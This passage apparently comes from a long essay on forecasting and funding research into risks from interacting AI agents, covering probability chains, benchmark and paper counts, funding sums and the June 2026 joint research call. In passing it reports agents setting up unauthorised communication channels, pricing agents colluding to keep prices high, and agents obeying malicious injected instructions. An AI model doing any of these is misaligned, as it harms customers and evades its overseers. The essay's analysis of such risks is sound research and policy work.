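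Forecasters can improve on a poor starting estimate by watching for early signs of harm. Useful signs for multi-agent risks might be the share of online purchases in which both sides use agents, the number of firms that depend on the same model, and reports of agents setting up channels that nobody gave them. A sign is informative only if it is more likely to appear when serious harm is coming than when it isn't. Suppose the starting estimate is 2.4% and the sign is three times as likely when harm is coming. The odds of harm then triple, and the estimate rises to about 6.9%. If the sign would appear anyway as agents became popular, the estimate should stay at 2.4%.

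### A chain of probabilities

Another method is to break the harm into steps and estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Here is an invented example for severe multi-agent harm within some fixed period:

- There is a 0.8 chance that agents with different principals come to deal with each other widely.
- If they do, there is a 0.3 chance that this causes harms that other safety work misses.
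- If it does, there is a 0.1 chance that the damage is severe.

The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

The main benefit is that people can see where they disagree. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor might accept the first number and reject the third, while Christiano would probably have questioned the second. The result is proportional to each input, so raising the chance of severe damage from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the total to 7.2%.

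Small uncertainties about the probability of each step can produce a large uncertainty about the total. Neither a sceptic's guesses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 nor a pessimist's guesses of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.3 would be absurd, but the sceptic's multiply to 0.1% and the pessimist's to about 17%, which is 171 times as high.

A chain also leaves out any route to the harm that skips one of its steps. This one begins with agents of different principals, so it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, in which all the agents belonged to OpenAI. Suppose that teams of agents under one principal are certain to be common, have a 0.2 chance of causing harms that other work misses, and, if they do, have a 0.1 chance of causing severe damage. That route adds a 2% chance of severe harm. If the two routes are independent, the chance of severe harm by at least one of them is 1 − (0.976 × 0.98), or about 4.4%,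 nearly twice the 2.4% for the first route alone.

Long chains of steps tend to give low probabilities for another reason. Ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each multiply to only 11%, and a forecaster can always think of one more step. The multiplication is correct, but people often estimate a later step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. For example, severe damage would be more likely than it seems today if agents were trading everywhere and already causing harm that nobody had prepared for. The opposite mistake is to list so many routes to harm that some of them overlap, which makes the total too high.

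Even if the 2.4% estimate were reliable, a funder would still need to know how much additional spending would reduce it. If $10 million of research lowered the second number from 0.3 to 0.29, the total would fall from 2.4% to 2.32%. With $100 billion of damage at stake, that reduction of 0.08 percentage points would be worth $80 million, eight times the cost of the research. If the research lowered the second number by only 0.001, the benefit would be $8 million, and the money would be better spent elsewhere. No survey has measured this effect. O'Brien's question about tractability comes closest, but "significant, measurable" progress in a research area could mean a reduction of either 0.01 or 0.001.

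### What forecasts of AI progress can add

People have put far more effort into forecasting AI capabilities than into forecasting harm from groups of agents. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, found that its median expert seems to be underestimating AI progress. If so, agents that can run a business or negotiate a contract may arrive sooner than most experts expect, leaving less time to prepare.

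In the invented chain, faster progress might raise the first number from 0.8 to 0.9, which alone would raise the total only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Its effect on the other two numbers matters more, but the direction isn't clear. Anthropic's strongest model was better than its predecessors at sharing information and settling disputes. If that lowers the second number to 0.2, the total falls to 1.8%. But companies will also trust more capable agents with larger decisions. If the second number stays at 0.3 and the third, the chance of severe damage, doubles to 0.2, the total rises to 5.4%.

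Experts can also underestimate AI progress while overestimating its risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to expect too little progress, while Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists like theirs may expect too many catastrophes. These are different groups of people, but one person could make both mistakes. Experts' underestimates of how quickly AI improves therefore don't justify raising every estimate of multi-agent harm. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions, which were good on technology and poor on its social effects, are a reason to keep forecasts of progress separate from forecasts of risk.

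## How much research and money the field gets, and how funders decide

None of the expert surveys measured how much work is already being done on multi-agent risks. The claim that few people work on them therefore depends on counts of papers, tests and grants, which give very different answers.

### Safety papers from AI companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) categorised 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put none of them under multi-agent safety, while 31 dealt with better ways to use human feedback in training and 19 with working out what goes on inside a model.

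The companies were doing more multi-agent research than this suggests. Delaney and colleagues looked through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the companies. They gave each paper only one category. They acknowledge that their search missed Melting Pot, a DeepMind test of how agents behave in groups, including whether they cooperate. They add that DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, although the team doesn't describe its work as safety research.

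They expected the gap to last because they did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to study multi-agent safety. For each area, they considered whether research would improve a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. Their forecast now looks too pessimistic. By 2026 Anthropic was running experiments with dozens of agents at a time, and Google DeepMind was helping to fund outside researchers. One reason may be that companies now sell teams of agents, so learning how agents interact also improves their products.

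Delaney and colleagues also found no papers on controlling untrusted AI, which means getting useful work out of a model that may be misaligned without letting it do harm. A year later, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the groups working on this. A count of zero papers from 2024 is therefore weak evidence that a topic is neglected in 2026.

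The count also covers only companies, and others may be filling the gap. Companies published only two papers on safety by design, which includes attempts to build AI systems with mathematical proofs that they are safe. But ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, was already backing such proofs with £59 million, so the paper count left out most of the money going into that area.

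### Benchmarks for groups of agents

A count of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, points the other way. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) found 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine were mainly about multi-agent risks, more than for any of the other nine kinds of risk they considered. Attacks on an agent's memory came second with seven, and no benchmark was mainly about robustness. Eight of the nine multi-agent benchmarks date from 2025 or early 2026.

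By this measure, multi-agent risk is one of the less neglected parts of agent safety. But the nine benchmarks are similar and fairly immature. All of them test agents in isolated environments with limited tools, and none tests whether failures cascade through groups of agents in real use. Only two of the nine had passed peer review, compared with five of the seven memory benchmarks.

Six of the nine test either attacks on a group of agents or leaks of private information. AgentLeak showed that a company that checks only its agents' final output will miss 41.7% of privacy violations. SafeAgents found that attacks involving risky code succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a centrally managed team. These results are useful, and SafeAgents includes the single-agent comparison that many experiments lack. However, a company could look for and fix most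 of these faults in its own team of agents.

The other three benchmarks deal with collusion. ColludeBench, for example, includes a market with two sellers and an auction, where the agents' owners would be rivals. So even in this fast-growing area, researchers have paid less attention to multi-principal problems.

The number of benchmarks is also a poor guide to how many people are involved. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models until their answers improve, and that 10 to 50 work on making models forget dangerous knowledge. If, for illustration, each of the nine multi-agent benchmarks had taken five people one year, all nine would have taken 45 person-years, less than a tenth of the work that goes into iterative alignment in a single year.

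### What changes if older research counts

Researchers studied interacting agents long before language models could act as agents. In 2020 Critch scored several research areas out of 10 for neglect. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 5 for 2015 and 4 for 2020, and predicted that it would score 0 by 2030 because programs that learn by playing against each other are useful for building better AI. He gave research on holding AI systems and their developers accountable 8 for 2015, 7 for 2020 and 5 for 2030. He called all his scores entirely subjective.

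Critch did not expect the growth of multi-agent reinforcement learning to make the field pay more attention to society, unless arguments like his changed people's minds. If he was right, a field can be crowded while its safety questions remain neglected.

He also noticed that "neglect" can mean either that little work exists or that there is much less than there ought to be. Research on how people and robots interact was already an established field, so someone hoping to shape a small, new field should consider it less neglected than his score implied. But he wanted most AI researchers to move into it, and it was tiny compared with that goal. People who call multi-agent safety neglected may likewise mean either thing. Only the first meaning belongs in the formula for the value of the next dollar, because the second already includes a judgement about importance and using it would count importance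 twice.

The effect of including older research depends on how much of it applies to today's agents. As an invented example, suppose 100 people work specifically on risks from interacting AI agents, and 5,000 work on game theory, market design and older multi-agent systems.

| Share of the older work that applies | Effective number of researchers | Value of one more researcher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
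| 2% | 200 | 1/2 |
| 20% | 1,100 | 1/11 |

So if a fifth of the older work applies, the field is eleven times less neglected than it appears from the specialists' numbers. The share probably varies by subject. For example, much of economists' theory of collusion applies to pricing agents. But human traders never bargain with exact copies of themselves, so the theory may apply less well to agents that developers can copy exactly.

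A large body of older work also makes new researchers more productive, because they can start from existing results. This makes the field more tractable, which partly offsets its being less neglected. A funder could support work that is both tractable and neglected by paying economists and game theorists to work with people who understand language models.

### Where the money goes

The main sums with published figures are these:

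| Date | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2020 | Cooperative AI Foundation, when founded | $15 million | Cooperation among people and machines |
| By 2024 | ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme | £59 million | AI systems with proofs of safety |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project | More than £27 million | Making AI systems act as intended |
| June 2026 | Joint call for multi-agent research | Up to $10 million | Safety of agents with different principals |

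The rows can't simply be added up. The Cooperative AI Foundation is a partner in the joint call, so part of the $10 million may come from money in the first row. ARIA is also a partner, and its separate Scaling Trust programme studies how agents could make secure agreements without an intermediary. Adding that programme's budget to the $10 million might count some of ARIA's money twice. The sums also cover different periods, since a foundation can spread its founding gift over many years, while projects under the joint call last one or two.

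The Alignment Project is the most useful comparison because it also pays outside researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute runs it with support from companies and other governments. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. At $1.35 to the pound, the project has about 3.6 times as much money as the joint call. If these were the only two budgets and both problems were equally tractable, the next dollar would do more good on multi-agent risks as long as those risks were at least 28% as important as alignment.

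But there are many other budgets. If the 500 people working on iterative alignment cost $400,000 each, which is also an invented figure, they add $200 million a year, and alignment gets more than 20 times as much as the joint call. That falls within Rohin Shah's 2020 estimate of 10 to 100 times, although he was comparing only the efforts of people in effective altruism.

Whether those 500 people should count as alignment researchers is debatable. Many of them work on making products give better answers, which companies would pay for even if nobody worried about safety. Anyone who counts them should also count the engineers who stop a company's agents from duplicating each other's work. Leaving both groups out is probably fairer, but then neither figure covers most of what companies spend.

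### The June 2026 call

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the joint call on 11 June. The other partners are the Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA, Google's charitable arm Google.org, and Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Google DeepMind argued that researchers lack tools to predict or measure what happens when large groups of agents interact.

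Shah now directs AGI safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind. He said in MIT Technology Review's *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start* that "there just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet" and that he would like there to be one. He hoped the money would start research outside technology companies, because academics can look further ahead than company researchers.

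Taken literally, Shah's statement is hard to reconcile with nine benchmarks, a foundation and a report with 44 authors. It makes more sense if a "field" is a community whose members share methods and build on each other's results. Li and colleagues found that agent-safety benchmarks in general had been developed largely independently and used incompatible measures. Shah was also promoting a grant programme, so he had a reason to stress how much remained to be done.

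Shah slightly favoured alignment in 2021 and may still do so despite supporting the joint call, because someone can think alignment deserves most of the money and still want $10 million to go elsewhere. But agents are much closer to widespread use than they were in 2021. In June 2026 he thought the economy was only a few months away from having enough of them for the risks to become a real concern.

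### What the call pays for

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners divide the research into four areas:

- Sandboxes and testbeds are simulated environments, such as markets or workplaces, where researchers can safely watch large numbers of agents over long periods.
- The science of agent networks covers how groups acquire abilities, goals or weaknesses that their members lack.
- Agent infrastructure includes the systems through which agents identify themselves, build reputations and make commitments.
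- Oversight and control includes methods for detecting collusion, tracing a failure to the agent that caused it, and slowing down or pausing a group.

The partners consider sandboxes especially important, because without realistic shared environments researchers can't easily compare their results. They want sandbox builders to explain when the results should be trusted. They also welcome methods that check simulations against records from real deployments. Such records could help show how often the failures seen in experiments happen in practice.

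The partners prefer to test and strengthen existing protocols rather than quickly design better ones to prevent lock-in. They think a new protocol would struggle to displace one that is already becoming entrenched. This is a sensible choice for a small budget, though it won't fix a protocol whose basic design is unsafe.

Applicants can request up to $300,000 for exploratory work and pilot studies, or $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious projects. The full $10 million would pay for ten of the largest grants or about 33 grants of $300,000. Universities and other non-profit bodies anywhere in the world can apply. Companies can take part but can't lead a project, and nobody can use the money for lobbying.

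Applications closed in August, and the partners promised decisions in autumn 2026. By 7 October they did not appear to have announced any awards.

### The test of philanthropic fit

One of the Cooperative AI Foundation's criteria for the joint call is "philanthropic fit". Applicants should show that a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. The partners can therefore apply the market objection to each project without deciding whether markets will deal with multi-agent risks as a whole.

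Suppose one team wants to make shopping agents better at ignoring malicious instructions. Shops and their customers lose money when an agent obeys a fraudster, so companies already have a good reason to pay for this work. The proposal would probably do badly. Another team wants to detect when sellers' agents are keeping prices high. This proposal fits well, because the sellers profit from high prices and won't pay to expose them.

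A proposal for a common way to verify agents' identities is harder to judge. Every large company might benefit from a common system but prefer that everyone use its own. If the companies can't agree, a neutral researcher could help them, so the proposal might merit funding even though they want the result.

If there is an 80% chance that companies would soon have done the same work anyway, a grant can be expected to achieve a fifth of what it seems to. Neither applicants nor funders can know that probability, and applicants have an incentive to underestimate it. Estimating it is still useful because it makes them explain why a problem is neglected, which counting papers does not.

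Google sells agents and is helping to fund research on how they interact, so the argument that companies won't pay for such research doesn't hold for every company. But Google may be less interested in finding out whether its own agents overcharge people. The other partners can fund that work, and several independent funders would be better placed to do so than Google alone.

The dangers that Shah and James Fox of Schmidt Sciences described to MIT Technology Review were mostly larger versions of familiar internet problems, such as scams and cyberattacks. The security industry is already paid to deal with these, which makes the test more important. Refael Angel, co-founder of the security company Akeyless, welcomed the money but warned that safety researchers can neglect dull, existing problems in favour of exotic ones that may never happen. Fox replied that several risks had moved from hypothetical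 to real within a few years. Both points are fair. The dull problems are urgent, but companies are also more likely to pay to solve them.

### What other funders support

Several funders have supported multi-agent work alongside other subjects. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies created, manages an AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a University of Toronto project on how punishing bad behaviour might regulate groups of language models. The fund chose this project and others from more than 100 proposals. Other grants in the same round went to research on how well AI can help with cyberattacks and other large-scale harms.

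The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* is devoted to multi-agent security. The institute favours practical tools that people can test in realistic settings over pure theory. It also favours systems that protect weaker participants from more powerful ones, which matters because people with weaker agents in the office market got worse deals without noticing. The joint call is more open to theory, including attempts to define when a group of agents has a goal of its own.

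The Alignment Project concentrates on making individual systems do what people intend. The British government funds it on the grounds that more powerful models might otherwise act in ways that are hard to predict or control, and that safer systems will win public trust and spread faster. Neither reason implies that multi-agent work is less valuable, and the government's research agency is helping to pay for the joint call.

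Arb Research names Coefficient Giving and the AI Security Institute among the funders of work on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Their support for that work doesn't show how they rank multi-agent risks. A funder's lack of a multi-agent programme counts against the field only if the funder considers the risks small. It may instead think another funder has them covered, or it may not have received a good proposal.

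### Choosing by the value of the next dollar

Some funders try to spend each dollar where it will do the most good. This approach favours neglected problems, but each grant makes a problem less neglected. In the earlier worked example, problem A was ten times as important as problem B but got $200 million a year, while B got $10 million, so the next dollar did twice as much good on B. If the joint call gave B another $10 million in one year, the next dollar would do equal good on either problem.

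The grant still does about 40% more good on B than it would on A, even though its last dollar does no more good there. With logarithmic returns, the good a grant does is proportional to importance multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of new spending to old. Doubling B's budget is worth 1 × ln(2), or 0.69, while giving A the same money is worth 10 × ln(210 ÷ 200), or 0.49. If the grant is spread over two years, B's budget is only $15 million a year, and its next dollar still does a third more good than A's.

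This example shows that an argument from 2020 or 2024 can stop being persuasive after only a few grants. It doesn't show that multi-agent work has now reached the right size, because the $10 million starting budget is invented. A funder deciding in 2027 will need to know what the joint call paid for and what other funders and companies did in the meantime.

### Keeping a share for uncertain bets

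Other funders split their money among several approaches because they don't trust their estimates enough to choose just one. Delaney and colleagues recommend backing different approaches from those AI companies pursue, so that if one kind of protection fails to stop a danger, there is another in place. Because nobody can reliably predict which research will succeed, they also think funders should often back projects that will probably fail but would achieve a great deal if they worked.

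For example, suppose a funder thinks there is an 80% chance that the main danger comes from single AI systems and a 20% chance that it comes from interactions between systems. If the problems are otherwise equal and returns are logarithmic, the field's total funding should be split 80:20. If alignment work on single systems already gets $95 million and multi-agent work gets $5 million, the funder should give all its money to multi-agent work, rather than splitting it 80:20, until that area has received another $18.75 million, which would bring its share of the total to 20%.

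This can go wrong if several funders reach the same conclusion without talking to each other. If three of them each give $18.75 million, multi-agent work gets 39% of the money, almost twice the share any of them wanted. A joint call helps the five partners avoid this, because they can see each other's plans. It does less to coordinate them with funders outside the group.

Reserving a fixed share of funding for uncertain projects can also become an excuse for funding weak ones. Delaney and colleagues warn that funders can't identify good grants just by counting neglected areas, since they must also consider how promising the research is, whether it could do harm, and who is best placed to pay for it.

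### Small grants that buy information

A funder who can't tell whether to spend $10 million on multi-agent work can pay for a pilot study first. Suppose $10 million spent on alignment does 10 units of good. The same amount spent on multi-agent work has a 30% chance of doing 25 units and a 70% chance of doing 1, which averages 8.2. Without more information, the funder should choose alignment.

Suppose a $300,000 pilot would reveal which case is true. The funder would switch to multi-agent work in the 30% of cases where it produces 25 units, and stay with alignment otherwise. The average would rise to 14.5 units, or about 14 after paying for the pilot. Even if the pilot's result were correct only 80% of the time, the average after its cost would be about 12, compared with 10 for funding alignment without a pilot.

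A pilot does not help a funder decide, however, if it always ends by recommending further research. Researchers rarely report that their own subject deserves less money. A funder can reduce this problem by stating beforehand which results would lead it to stop funding the work. It might, for instance, pay for a larger study of collusion only if agents built on different developers' models also keep prices high.

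The joint call partly follows this approach, since its lower tier pays for pilots. Schmidt Sciences also usually funds long projects as a series of one-year gifts, and renews them only if the work is going well. This makes it harder for a university to offer a young researcher a secure job, though Schmidt Sciences can pay several years in advance where a university's rules require it.

### Whether the field needs money or people

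Funding helps only if people are available to do the work. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 capable teams want to study multi-agent risks and each can make good use of $300,000 a year, for a total of $6 million a year. Another $4 million a year would go to weaker projects or attract people from other fields. Moving those people would achieve nothing if they were already doing equally valuable safety work.

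The evidence on this is mixed. Many of the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed might be able to move into the field, and students seem keen too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports that the students it chose as Scholars ranked in the top 1% of applicants, which implies at least 100 applicants. Scholars can receive up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years.

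A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will usually take several years to finish and needs a supervisor who already knows the subject. If such supervisors are scarce, funding more students won't make the field grow much faster. Helping an established economist learn to experiment on AI agents could produce results sooner. The joint call allows this, since applicants can use the money for experienced researchers as well as students.

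The awards should help show what the field lacks. If the partners spend the full $10 million and still have to reject excellent proposals, more money would help. If they spend much less, good teams may be scarce, although the partners might also have set their standards too high or received too many proposals for work that companies would do anyway.
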